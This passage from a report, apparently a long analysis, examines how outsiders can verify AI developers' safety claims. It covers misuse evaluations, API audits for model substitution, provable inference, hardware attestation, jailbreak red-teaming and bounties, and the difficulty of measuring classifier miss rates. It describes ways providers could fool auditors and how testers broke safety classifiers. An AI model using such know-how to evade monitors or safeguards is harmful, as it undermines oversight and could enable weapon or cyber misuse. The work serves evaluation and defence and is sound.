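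OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its High level of biological risk, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI and SecureBio together ran four more tests, on which it performed about as well as o3 overall and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight model that was already available.

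The hacking version scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker relying only on repeated attempts would need 367 per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

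The study gives several reasons it may have underestimated the model. The training set was small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management or giving up too soon, which a better scaffold might partly correct.

OpenAI also compared its retrained model with rival open-weight models that it hadn't retrained. This understated what the rivals could do, and so tended to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The comparison therefore supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk, but not the separate claim that the model couldn't reach the High level. As Wallace and colleagues point out, a series of releases that each add little could still make open models dangerous.

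METR (2025) was one of the outside groups that reviewed the study before publication. It read a draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from another OpenAI model with similar training. It didn't rerun the experiments, so in the Forum's terms this was confirmation by reviewing the method. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days, and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

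METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. After METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the protocol test that o3 had also failed to pass at expert level, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated the models' performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the training data with deliberate errors on METR's advice. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

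Since the release, an outsider has needed nobody's permission to download gpt-oss, remove its refusals and train it on whatever data she likes. She can't repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly, because OpenAI kept the retrained weights and some of the data private, used internal training software, and tested a slightly earlier version than the one it released. She can still refute OpenAI's claim if she can train the public model to do something that OpenAI said it couldn't be trained to do, and anyone else with the weights and her method can check her work.

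If she fails, how strongly her result suggests that the model lacks the capability depends on how hard she tried. Few outsiders can spend millions of dollars on computing time, and OpenAI used what it considers its most effective training methods. The best evidence of inability for this model may still come from the developer, though outsiders can keep looking for a counterexample as long as copies of the weights exist.

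### Whether a low score means a safe model

An evaluator who reproduces a developer's score may still not know why the developer thinks the score is safe. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in spring 2025 was that they mostly didn't explain this. For example, OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High level even though it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. That judgment seemed to depend a good deal on the fourth test, ProtocolQA, where o3 didn't beat the baseline, but OpenAI hadn't said how much.

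Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's results on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat human experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test. This doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous, since making a weapon takes more than exam knowledge. But a reader who learned only that it had outscored earlier Gemini models wouldn't have known how it compared with experts.

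Reed and colleagues compared these companies' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. None of the three gave full details of elicitation or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The comparison covers only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving over time. In August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* still described misuse assessments as frequently opaque.

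Developers sometimes explain why a low score is reassuring. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on OpenAI's hacking tests probably lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks on its own, while a model that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. The argument is reasonable if the tests measure necessary skills and the elicitation was good, but it applies only to low scores. Once a model passes the tests, the developer needs harder ones or a different argument.

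When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

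Holistic judgement has some merit, because a rigid threshold on a poor test could force a bad decision in either direction. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for it while the science of testing is immature, and they ask only for an indicative statement of what evidence would raise the company's estimate of risk. But if a threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer moved it after seeing the results. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before each round of testing. The evaluator in the imaginary case could then confirm that the developer had settled on 10% before seeing the 60 failures.

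## Whether the tested system is the one in use

The evaluator in the imaginary case watched the model fail 60 times, which is good evidence that it falls below the developer's 10% threshold. But she tested one copy of the model with one set of tools. Her result applies to the public product only if the developer serves customers the same weights, with settings that make the model no more capable than it was in her test. Whether it does depends on what its servers are currently running, so any capability claim about a product includes an operational claim, however good the test was.

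Customers can't confirm from the output that they are using the tested system. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that customers who send a prompt to a hosted model get only text back. They can't tell which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether the provider cut the answer short.

### Unrepresentative tests and configuration drift

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors about abstraction errors, wrong conclusions that come from treating a part or a simplified version of a system as the whole. An auditor makes a similar mistake if she tests a version of a model that doesn't represent the product.

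In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a popularity ranking in which people vote between two anonymous models' answers. That version came second, but the version whose weights Meta released came 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later. Meta had described its entry as an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

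A company gains by entering a better model in a ranking than the one it sells, whereas it would gain by submitting a weaker one to a test for dangerous abilities. The tested model can also differ from the one in use without any intent to mislead, because developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. A tester who saw only the earlier of the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested might have underestimated the model.

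Configuration drift is a different problem, in which the test represents the product at first but the product later changes, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the imaginary developer allowed the model 2 million tokens per attempt during the test and later lets customers use 50 million. Based on UK AISI's estimate of what larger token budgets add, that change alone could put the model over the threshold.

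Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they apply, and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They want continuous automated monitoring for parts of a system that change quickly, including the API's behavior. The evaluator could write that her finding applies to specific weights with a specific token limit, but she would then need a way to notice when the developer changed either.

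### Comparing the live service with a reference copy

One way to notice that a live service is running a different model from the one tested is to compare its answers with those of a reference copy of the tested model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run a reference copy. For a closed model, the evaluator needs continued access to the version she tested, or a large set of saved answers from it.

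She then runs a two-sample test. She sends the same prompts to both systems and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Since models answer with some randomness, two samples from the same model will differ too. To estimate how much, she shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two sets, measures the difference again, and repeats this many times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the systems differ. When the systems are the same, she will be wrong about 5% of the time.

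*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a variant that needs only one live answer per prompt. The auditor collects many reference answers to the prompt and finds where the live answer ranks among them. If the live system runs the same model as the reference system, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. Ranks that bunch together show that the live system differs from the reference.

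Providers often change a model's setup for legitimate reasons. They may choose their own temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), penalise repetition, or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that once an auditor adjusts the rank-based test to tolerate such choices, the test never detects a provider that answers 10% of 200 requests with a different model. An older two-sample test did no better.

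The method in *API-TAIL* gives each answer a score for how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave it. Hₜ is the average surprise at that position under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The auditor needs the model's weights to compute these. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should usually be within a few units of zero.

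The auditor next picks the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, because a provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. Then she counts the answers that still score above 3. If an honest provider's scores followed a bell curve exactly, she would expect about 0.3 such answers in 200. In practice, she sets the threshold by simulating audits of honest providers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and using the most lenient result.

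The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. To measure detection, TokenRhythm mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table shows the share of 200-request audits that detected the mixture when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and providers used their default settings.

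| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

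The last two rows concern the same older release, served by an outside provider and by its developer. The audit usually detected the outside provider's version but almost never the developer's. When TokenRhythm doubled the number of requests to 400, detection at the 10% rate rose from 69% to 93% for the outside provider's version but stayed at 0% for the developer's. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who mostly worry about models closely related to the one they tested, such as a later version from the same training run.

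*API-TAIL* looks for a minority of odd answers, but a developer that switched versions would probably do so for everybody. The test might even mistake part of that change for a different temperature setting. An evaluator who knew the provider's settings might detect the switch better with an ordinary two-sample test.

Providers can also try to defeat these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that compress the model, switch at random between the right and wrong models, limit the information they return, or recognise an auditor's queries and answer those with the right model. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and prompts.

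But ordinary prompts may miss the differences that matter for safety. If two versions behave differently on only one prompt in 10,000, a set of 200 ordinary prompts has about a 2% chance of including such a prompt. If the evaluator adds prompts about hacking, they trigger the safeguards, which are designed to change the output. Anthropic openly sends blocked Fable 5 requests in its apps to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a test that included such requests would correctly detect that a different model had answered some of them.

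Checkers who hold the weights can use a more sensitive method. In *TOPLOC*, the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers during the run, and the checker reruns the model to see whether her numbers match. The method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Such methods need the weights, the full text the model read and the random seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has these. A government institute might have them if the developer agreed.

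### Proving which weights answered

Cryptography offers a way to check a closed model without seeing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. It can't feasibly find different weights with the same fingerprint, so it can't change the model later and claim it is the same one. The provider then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, so it is short, anyone can check it without interacting with the provider, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

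It may seem odd that someone could check a huge computation without repeating it. A simple example with matrices (tables of numbers) shows how this is possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying them. Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and reports the result as C. A checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million small multiplications, while computing C by the usual method takes a trillion. Provers do this arithmetic modulo a large prime p. If any entry of C is wrong, the chance that a random r misses the error is at most 1/p. FlashProve uses a p close to 2⁶⁴, so that chance would be about one in 18 billion billion. The provider has to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong C that passes the check.

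A proof system for a language model has to extend checks like this to every step, including those that aren't matrix multiplications, and keep the weights hidden. It also has to work with no checker present, so a hash function (which turns any data into a short, unpredictable string) generates the random challenges from what the provider has already committed to.

The evaluator could link her test to the product by asking for proofs during the test and noting the fingerprint. If a customer's replies later verified against the same fingerprint, they would be coming from the weights she tested. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.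 Developers also have a reason to want such proof, because it could reveal tampering by insiders.

The computing time needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second, and that proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. Constantin reports that only one team had produced proofs for this model before, and that it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens.

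Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and it can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The headline speed depends on proving 24 requests together. For a single request, it drops to about 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

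Few companies would use 72 times the GPU time for every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample afterwards. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7 to 9% to the GPU time. If the developer had used the wrong model for 1% of replies, an auditor who requested proofs of 300 random replies would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor would have to choose from a complete list of replies, and only after the developer had sent them.

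Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reported that neither Anthropic nor any other lab had plans to deploy the system. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

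FlashProve also caps a request at 1,024 tokens, far below the 50 million that UK AISI allowed per attempt in its cyber tests. Solberg, who built a rival system, notes further gaps. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check how the provider sampled from the model's probabilities, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes verification.

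A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves a slightly different computation from the one providers normally run. Models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. The integer version's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another.

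If a provider served the integer version to customers and the evaluator tested that same version, her results would carry over exactly. The model might lose little performance. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song objects that if the provider keeps serving the ordinary version, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply, because the two versions have diverged.

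Song's alternative leaves the ordinary version running and records its work. After the reply, the provider proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that cut costs by swapping in a cheaper model, which gets nearly every piece wrong. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a developer that had retrained only a few layers of the tested model, a change a safety evaluator would want to know about. Song's largest complete tests so far are also on small models.

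Even a perfect proof about weights leaves out part of what the evaluator needs to know, because the developer could raise the token limit or give the model better tools without changing the fingerprint. Song's design also commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule, so a system of this kind can cover more of the configuration if the developer includes it in the commitment.

### Trusting the chip

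Hardware attestation can identify a larger part of the system with much less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine loads its software, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with that key. A remote checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for software an auditor has already examined. This software can include the settings and classifiers as well as the model. It runs at close to its usual speed because nobody has to prove that the arithmetic was done correctly.

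As the checker, Song now has to trust the chipmaker. She relies on the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. She also relies on the auditor who examined the code, because a validly signed fingerprint is no use to her if nobody recognises it.

*Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, notes that attestation is available today but that the vendor's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion matters more in a safety audit than in most uses of attestation, because the auditor wants evidence that would hold up against the developer, which may own the building the chips are in. A hospital renting a server, by contrast, wants protection from strangers and perhaps from the cloud company.

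### Proof that a classifier ran

A classifier is also a model, so the same tools could in principle prove that a named classifier judged a given exchange. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, but says a provider could cover them with a separate commitment. The developer would publish a fingerprint of the classifier and its blocking threshold. For each exchange, it would prove that this classifier, given this text, returned a score below the threshold.

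Such a system would reveal unannounced updates. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after launch, it would have had to publish a new fingerprint, and outsiders would have known that their old test results no longer applied. Fable 5's cybersecurity screening would be harder to cover, because its first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activations. The proof would have to show that the probe read the activations the model computed while writing the reply being screened.

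The proof also wouldn't show when the classifier ran. Song's proofs establish that the provider holds a record of a valid computation, which it could have produced after sending the reply. This hardly matters for a harmless exchange, since the classifier would have allowed it anyway. If the classifier should have blocked the exchange, the provider has no valid proof to give, but outsiders would discover this only if someone asked for one.

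FlashProve suits a customer who suspects her provider of cheating and asks for proof. A user who gets help with a weapon because the classifier was off has no reason to ask for it, and the people who might be harmed don't know that the exchange took place. To catch this kind of failure, an auditor has to request the proof, and she must be able to choose among all exchanges, including those that neither the developer nor the user wants her to see.

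Attestation could prevent some unscreened exchanges. The developer could encrypt the weights and set up the hardware to release the key only to software that includes the classifier. That copy of the model could not then answer without screening. Other copies could still exist, and some do for good reasons. For example, Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and is supposed to run with fewer safeguards.

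A proof covers only the exchange it was produced for. Developer B could therefore attach a valid proof to every public reply while leaving its private route unscreened, much as Anthropic's contractor platforms were while the public product had its filters on. To rule out another route, an outsider would need either to confirm that she had the full list of exchanges, for instance by reconciling the logs with total traffic, or to account for every chip that could run the weights. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use provable inference to check that a provider's chips serve only approved models, but they could do this only for the chips they know about.

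## Testing how well classifiers resist attack

Even if a developer could prove that its classifier screened every exchange, outsiders would still want to know how hard the classifier is to fool. They can test a developer's claim that it resists attack, because anyone with an account can attack the live product. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), dated a week after Fable 5's launch, describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. But outsiders learn little from such tests about how the safeguard handles other users' requests.

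A failed attack is evidence of a good safeguard only if the model could have done the task without the safeguard. Before the June launch, Anthropic (2026) had testers attack Fable 5's cyber safeguards using tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If a tester couldn't get Fable 5 to finish one, the likely reason was a refusal or a block.

### Hours, testers and the definition of success

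Red teams care most about universal jailbreaks. Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that these let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, rather than just get one toxic answer.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which testers tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. After they had seven answers, the last took at least three more hours.

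The results also depended on the pass mark. An answer passed if it contained enough of the details that an unguarded model tends to give. On one question the pass mark was 4 points, and jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 while the unguarded model's answers averaged 9.6. Jailbreaks may make answers worse, but Anthropic notes that testers also moved on as soon as they passed, so a patient attacker might have got more detail.

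For Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty with the security company Gray Swan. By 5 June 2026, the public part had received about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and two people or teams found jailbreaks for a single task. Anthropic believes the attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours in total, which is about 36 seconds each. If more than 30 people shared those hours equally, each spent less than the 33 hours that the fastest successful tester needed in 2025.

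Skill also varies among testers. If about 1.2% of capable testers can find a universal jailbreak, as in the 2025 challenge, a group of 50 such testers has a 55% chance of including nobody who can. A bounty may therefore yield nothing because nobody with enough skill took part. Anthropic acknowledges that identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts in the private part of the bounty.

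The table summarises some of the tests in Anthropic's June system card.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
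| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

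### What the government testers found

UK AISI and the unnamed partner both tried to get single harmful answers past the launch version of the safeguards. The partner used 30 jailbreaks that were already public and got no harmful answers. UK AISI developed its own jailbreaks and had one working within a few hours. The partner's result was good evidence that Fable 5 resisted known attacks, but not that it would resist new ones.

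The comparison with the bounty is less clear, because bounty participants had to complete whole tasks, so UK AISI's first jailbreak might not have won a prize. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers came close to that for long tasks, at least in this short test, but not for single questions. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against using the hours to compare Fable 5 with other models, since it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went.

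Government testers had also found serious weaknesses the year before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they discovered several universal jailbreaks. One led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic had given the testers versions of the model with different levels of protection, documents on the safeguards' design, and lists of known weaknesses. In the company's experience, bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle problems.

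Other companies' safeguards have also failed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The summary of Davies's talk reports a 100% success rate across all systems, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. If every safeguard eventually fails, it is more useful to measure how much time and skill an attacker needs.

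### Disputed breaks

A count of jailbreaks depends on who decides what qualifies as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic rejected the claim.

The Amazon report that preceded the June export controls led to a similar disagreement. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat this comparison. Outsiders can check how much harm a known bypass makes possible more easily than how often bypasses happen, because the harm depends partly on the model's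 capabilities.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with industry partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion counts as merely informational, however well it works. The scale is reasonable for deciding which problems to fix first. But a low score can mean that the safeguard failed on something harmless, so anyone judging robustness needs the list of failures as well as their scores.

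Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 before its September release. Anthropic reports that the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They submitted 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted security work and that its policy allowed Fable 5.1's contributions to the other ten. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, but a weaker model supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report testing this. An outsider with the transcripts could run that test.

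### Knowing when the classifier fired

When an attack fails, the tester learns more if she knows why. The classifier may have blocked it, the model may have refused on its own, or the model may have tried to answer and got it wrong. Fable 5's apps show a notice when they switch to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Without that notice, she could also mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's.

Knowing the classifier's score helps even more. A thief may need 100,000 tries to open a lock with five dials of ten digits if he learns only whether each try opens it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 50. A classifier's score is less reliable than a click, but a tester can use it to judge whether a change to her attack brought her closer to getting past the classifier. In 2025, Anthropic gave government testers direct access to scores and found that this let the testers refine their attacks.

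A tester with scores should find weaknesses faster than a criminal without them, so her hours probably underestimate the effort a criminal would need. Participants in the 2026 bounty, by contrast, couldn't use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker with an API account could do both, so the bounty may have made Fable 5 look more robust than it was.

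Developers can't give ordinary users all this information without also giving it to attackers. They can give it to selected testers, but then other outsiders can't repeat the tests under the same conditions.

### Testers' accounts and ordinary accounts

An ordinary user who sends thousands of forbidden requests will probably be banned, but a developer that wants a thorough test has to leave the testers' accounts open. The hours testers report therefore leave out the time a criminal would spend dealing with bans and registering new accounts, which may make an attack look easier than it is.

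Special accounts can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A developer that can recognise testers could give them a stricter classifier than other users get, or a different system for practical reasons. In the 2025 challenge, testers faced a classifier that was larger than Anthropic's production one and set to tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic warned that the production system might be less robust as a result. An outsider can look for such differences by repeating some of the attacks from an ordinary account, at the risk of a ban.

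Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring software on bounty traffic to see how well it identified people who got past the classifiers. This test could show whether the software recognises a successful attack. But bounty participants are there to attack the system, so the test can't show whether staff would notice one attacker among millions of ordinary customers.

### The miss rate in production

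Developers often report a classifier's recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, on their own set of examples. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the maximum recall on its set of harmful cyber requests. That result holds in production only if real attackers write similar requests, and they have strong reason to write different ones.

The unit of counting also matters. In one test of exploit-writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions (99%), but after an average of 27 turns. A developer could report this as near-perfect recall per session even if the model had given some useful help before the block.

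Measuring recall on real traffic is much harder, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | About 10,000 | About 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 9,989,900 | About 9,989,905 |

The developer's staff could read everything the classifier flagged and find the 95 harmful exchanges, which make up less than 1% of the pile. To calculate recall they also need the number of misses, and those are somewhere among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges. If they read 100,000 of these at random, the average number of misses they would find is

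5 × 100,000 / 9,989,905 ≈ 0.05

They would most likely find no misses. By the same reasoning as for the 60 failed exploits, finding zero in 100,000 exchanges gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 per 100,000, or roughly 300 misses in all the unflagged traffic. With 95 caught and up to 300 missed, they could conclude only that recall was probably above 24%. If the classifier had missed as many harmful exchanges as it caught, they would have had a 39% chance of finding none in the sample. They would need to read about 4.5 million exchanges to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five real misses.

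This also assumes the readers never make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one harmless exchange in 10,000 to be harmful, the sample would produce about ten false discoveries and, on average, 0.05 real ones.

The developer could improve on this search by having staff concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold, or by running a slower and more accurate classifier over the logs. Both methods should find ordinary mistakes, but they are less likely to find a successful jailbreak, because an attack that gets a harmful exchange past one classifier may well get it past another. Missed jailbreaks would make the estimate of recall too high, and the developer could not easily tell by how much.

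So a developer may not know its own miss rate. An outsider knows even less because she can't see the logs, but they wouldn't show her the miss rate either. She could instead send her own harmful requests from ordinary accounts and count how many get through. She would learn whether the live classifier performs as well as the tested one on the same requests, but not what real attackers are sending. Her test also wouldn't cover traffic on which the classifier doesn't run.

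### How robustness results age

UK AISI's pre-launch tests of Fable 5 covered safeguards that were in public use for only about three days before the export controls. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

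In August the retrained biology classifier cut blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September Fable 5.1 was released with cyber classifiers that let users look for flaws in source code and that raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

A developer can also change a classifier's threshold without retraining it. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin unusually large for Fable 5. A smaller margin blocks fewer legitimate requests but may let more attacks through. In the example above, a new threshold that halved the false alarms would flag about 5,000 fewer harmless exchanges. If the new threshold also doubled the misses from 5 to 10, the developer would be unlikely to notice by reading a random sample.

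Attackers also develop new methods. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier robustness results did not show whether a safeguard could withstand it. By June Trajectory Labs had spent about five days applying the technique to safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, although it had some success with single questions.

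Rerunning last year's attacks is a poor way to update an old result, because developers train their classifiers on attacks they know about. In 2025 Anthropic sorted about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on variations of the first half. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same exercise, however. To test a classifier against new kinds of attack, a tester has to invent some, which takes skilled people and many hours each time.

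She also needs the developer to renew any access beyond the ordinary. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had no part in testing that model before its release, a first for an Anthropic model. The system card's section on how robust Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are reports tests by Anthropic, two contractors and Gray Swan, but none by UK AISI. Anthropic retested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on a revised set of tasks and found them about equally robust against its automated attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to only two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. These results are encouraging, but they don't replace a fresh attempt by the team that got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours.

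## Coverage, monitoring, bans and incident response

Red teams test how a classifier handles the requests that reach it. A developer that relies on safeguards also has to claim that requests do reach the classifier. It usually claims as well that monitoring finds misuse the classifier let through, that staff ban the people responsible and keep them out, and that the company notices when something goes wrong, stops it and tells the people affected. All four claims concern other people's traffic, which an outside tester doesn't see.

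To prove that classifiers score every request, a developer would need a list of all requests that reached a model by any route, and a record that a classifier scored each one. The developer holds both the list and the scores. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on one large route to its models for eleven months.

### Eleven months without classifiers

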